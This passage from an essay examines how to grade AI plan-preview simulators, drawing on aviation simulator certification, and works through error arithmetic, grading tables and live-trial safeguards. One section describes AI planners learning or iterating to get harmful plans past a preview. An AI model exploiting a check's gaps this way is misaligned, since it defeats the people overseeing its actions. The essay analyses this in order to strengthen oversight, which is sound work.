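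This reply works for things the system can observe before it's too late to stop, such as the number of records. It doesn't work for customers' reactions, which come after the emails have gone out. A preview should earn no credit for predicting those reactions until someone has compared its predictions with how real customers react. Aviation has the same gap at the edge of its flight data, where an otherwise accurate simulator could still get a stall wrong.

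### Plans that happen once

A simulator level covers a class of tasks that thousands of crews repeat, so errors have many chances to show up. A company might move its customer database only once in ten years, so nobody can look up how accurate earlier previews of that plan were.

But a one-off plan usually consists of familiar steps, such as copying a table, changing a permission and sending a message. A preview tool could build a record on each kind of step across many companies and earn credit for it. The helicopter process similarly grants credit one rule at a time.

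The record would be less informative about how the steps combine. If a preview is right about each step 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all 20 steps of a plan only 82 percent of the time. A plan can also go wrong even when the preview of each step is accurate, as in the sandbox results from Zhao and colleagues.

Testers would also need many harmful examples. If a preview catches all 20 harmful plans in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than 1 percent, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. Harmful plans should be rare in real use, so testers would have to invent most of their examples, and these may be easier to catch than the plans agents actually write.

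### Planners that learn the preview

An AI planner may change its plans to suit the preview, whereas an A320 flies the same way whatever its simulator shows. *DynaWeb* (2026) describes training web agents inside a learned simulator of websites. An agent trained this way could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and if a reviewer later used the same simulator to preview the agent's plans, the preview would not reveal those mistakes.

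The problem can arise without any training. Suppose every plan that meets the manager's deadline is harmful, and the preview has a 90 percent chance of catching each one. If the system revises its plan after each rejection and the preview's errors are independent, the chance that a harmful plan gets through is 88 percent within 20 attempts and 27 percent within three. Similar revisions might all fail for the same reason, which would lower both figures, but a system that learns from each rejection could raise them.

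A reviewer can limit the damage. She can cap the number of attempts and ask to see the rejected plans, since a long list is a warning. She can check the final plan with a second preview that the planner has never trained on or received feedback from. Drexler calls for this kind of independent evaluation in his model. She can also measure the preview again whenever the planner changes, using plans the new planner wrote.

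Aviation has some experience of the problem, since the DC-8 pilots had grown used to a simulated stall that their real aircraft didn't have. But those pilots were not trying to get a bad manoeuvre past the simulator, and the FAA never had to allow for an aircraft that tried to. This is the most serious of the three differences, because a more capable planner will probably find a preview's gaps faster. A preview's grade should therefore include the name of the planner it was tested with.

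### A signature for one plan

The scheme below is an invented illustration, which borrows the four grades that the EU will use for simulator features. For a plan preview, they could mean the following:

- Specific: someone has recently compared the preview with this company's own systems.
- Representative: someone has compared it with similar systems.
- Generic: its builders relied on documentation or an AI model's general knowledge.
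- None: the preview leaves the feature out.

Here is how the manager might grade the preview of the database move and the email.

| Feature | What the preview uses | Grade | Live checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data state | A full rehearsal on last night's copy | Specific | Skip the 1 percent stage. Count and compare the records after the move. |
| Permissions | The real access rules with a test account | Representative | Read and change one record with the real account. |
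| Timing | A smaller computer that nobody else is using | Generic | Move 10 percent first, at a quiet hour, and measure the delay. |
| Outside services | An email service emulated from its documentation | Generic | Send the email to ten members of staff. |
| Human reactions | Nothing | None | Email 200 customers and wait two days before emailing the rest. |

The preview saves the manager one stage of the data move. She keeps the 10 percent stage even though the data rehearsal was excellent, because the copy ran on an otherwise idle computer and can't show how much the move will slow down the real one. An average grade would hide this limitation and overrate the preview of the email, the part of the plan that she can't reverse.

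She could earn more credit by improving the preview's weak features. If the email service's replies came from recordings of the real service, that feature's grade could rise to representative and she might skip the test on staff. Using a language model to play the customers could raise the grade for human reactions to generic. But the simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested were too polite and cooperative, so this preview would probably predict too few complaints, and she should still run the trial with 200 customers.

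The grades don't account for how much harm a mistake would do. The helicopter process handles this by rating how much depends on a simulation (influence) and how far the simulation goes beyond the test data (predictability). More simply, the manager could accept a generic grade for steps she can undo, such as copying records while the old database still exists, and require a specific grade or a live trial for steps she can't.

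### What a "90 percent" preview misses

A signature also guards against trusting a single accuracy figure. As an invented example, suppose the maker of a preview tool advertises that the tool catches 90 percent of harmful plans, and the company's AI system writes 20 harmful plans over several years. The manager would expect the preview to miss 2.

But suppose the maker measured the 90 percent only on harms to data and permissions, and 6 of the 20 harmful plans cause harm in ways the preview doesn't model. One of them might send an email that customers mistake for a scam. The preview misses all 6, plus 10 percent of the other 14, which is 1.4 on average. It therefore misses an average of 7.4 of the 20 harmful plans and catches 63 percent.

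In general, if there are N harmful plans, U of them cause harm only in unmodelled features, and the preview catches a share a of the rest, it misses on average:

U + (1 − a)(N − U)

The manager can use the formula to compare ways of doing better.

| Situation | Harmful plans missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% preview that models every source of harm | 2 |
| 90% preview, with 6 harms in features it doesn't model | 7.4 |
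| The same, after improving the preview to 99% | 6.1 |
| The 90% preview, plus a live trial that catches half of the 6 | 4.4 |

Making the preview far more accurate on the features it already models would catch only about one more harmful plan, while a fairly weak live trial would catch three more. So if the manager takes the 90 percent at face value and cancels the trial email, she removes a check that would catch more additional harmful plans than improving the preview would.

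In practice she wouldn't know that there were 6 such plans. She could estimate the number by randomly choosing one in ten of the plans that had earned credit and running every live check on them anyway. If she recorded which feature each surprise came from, she would learn which grades to lower and whether the signature needed another row.
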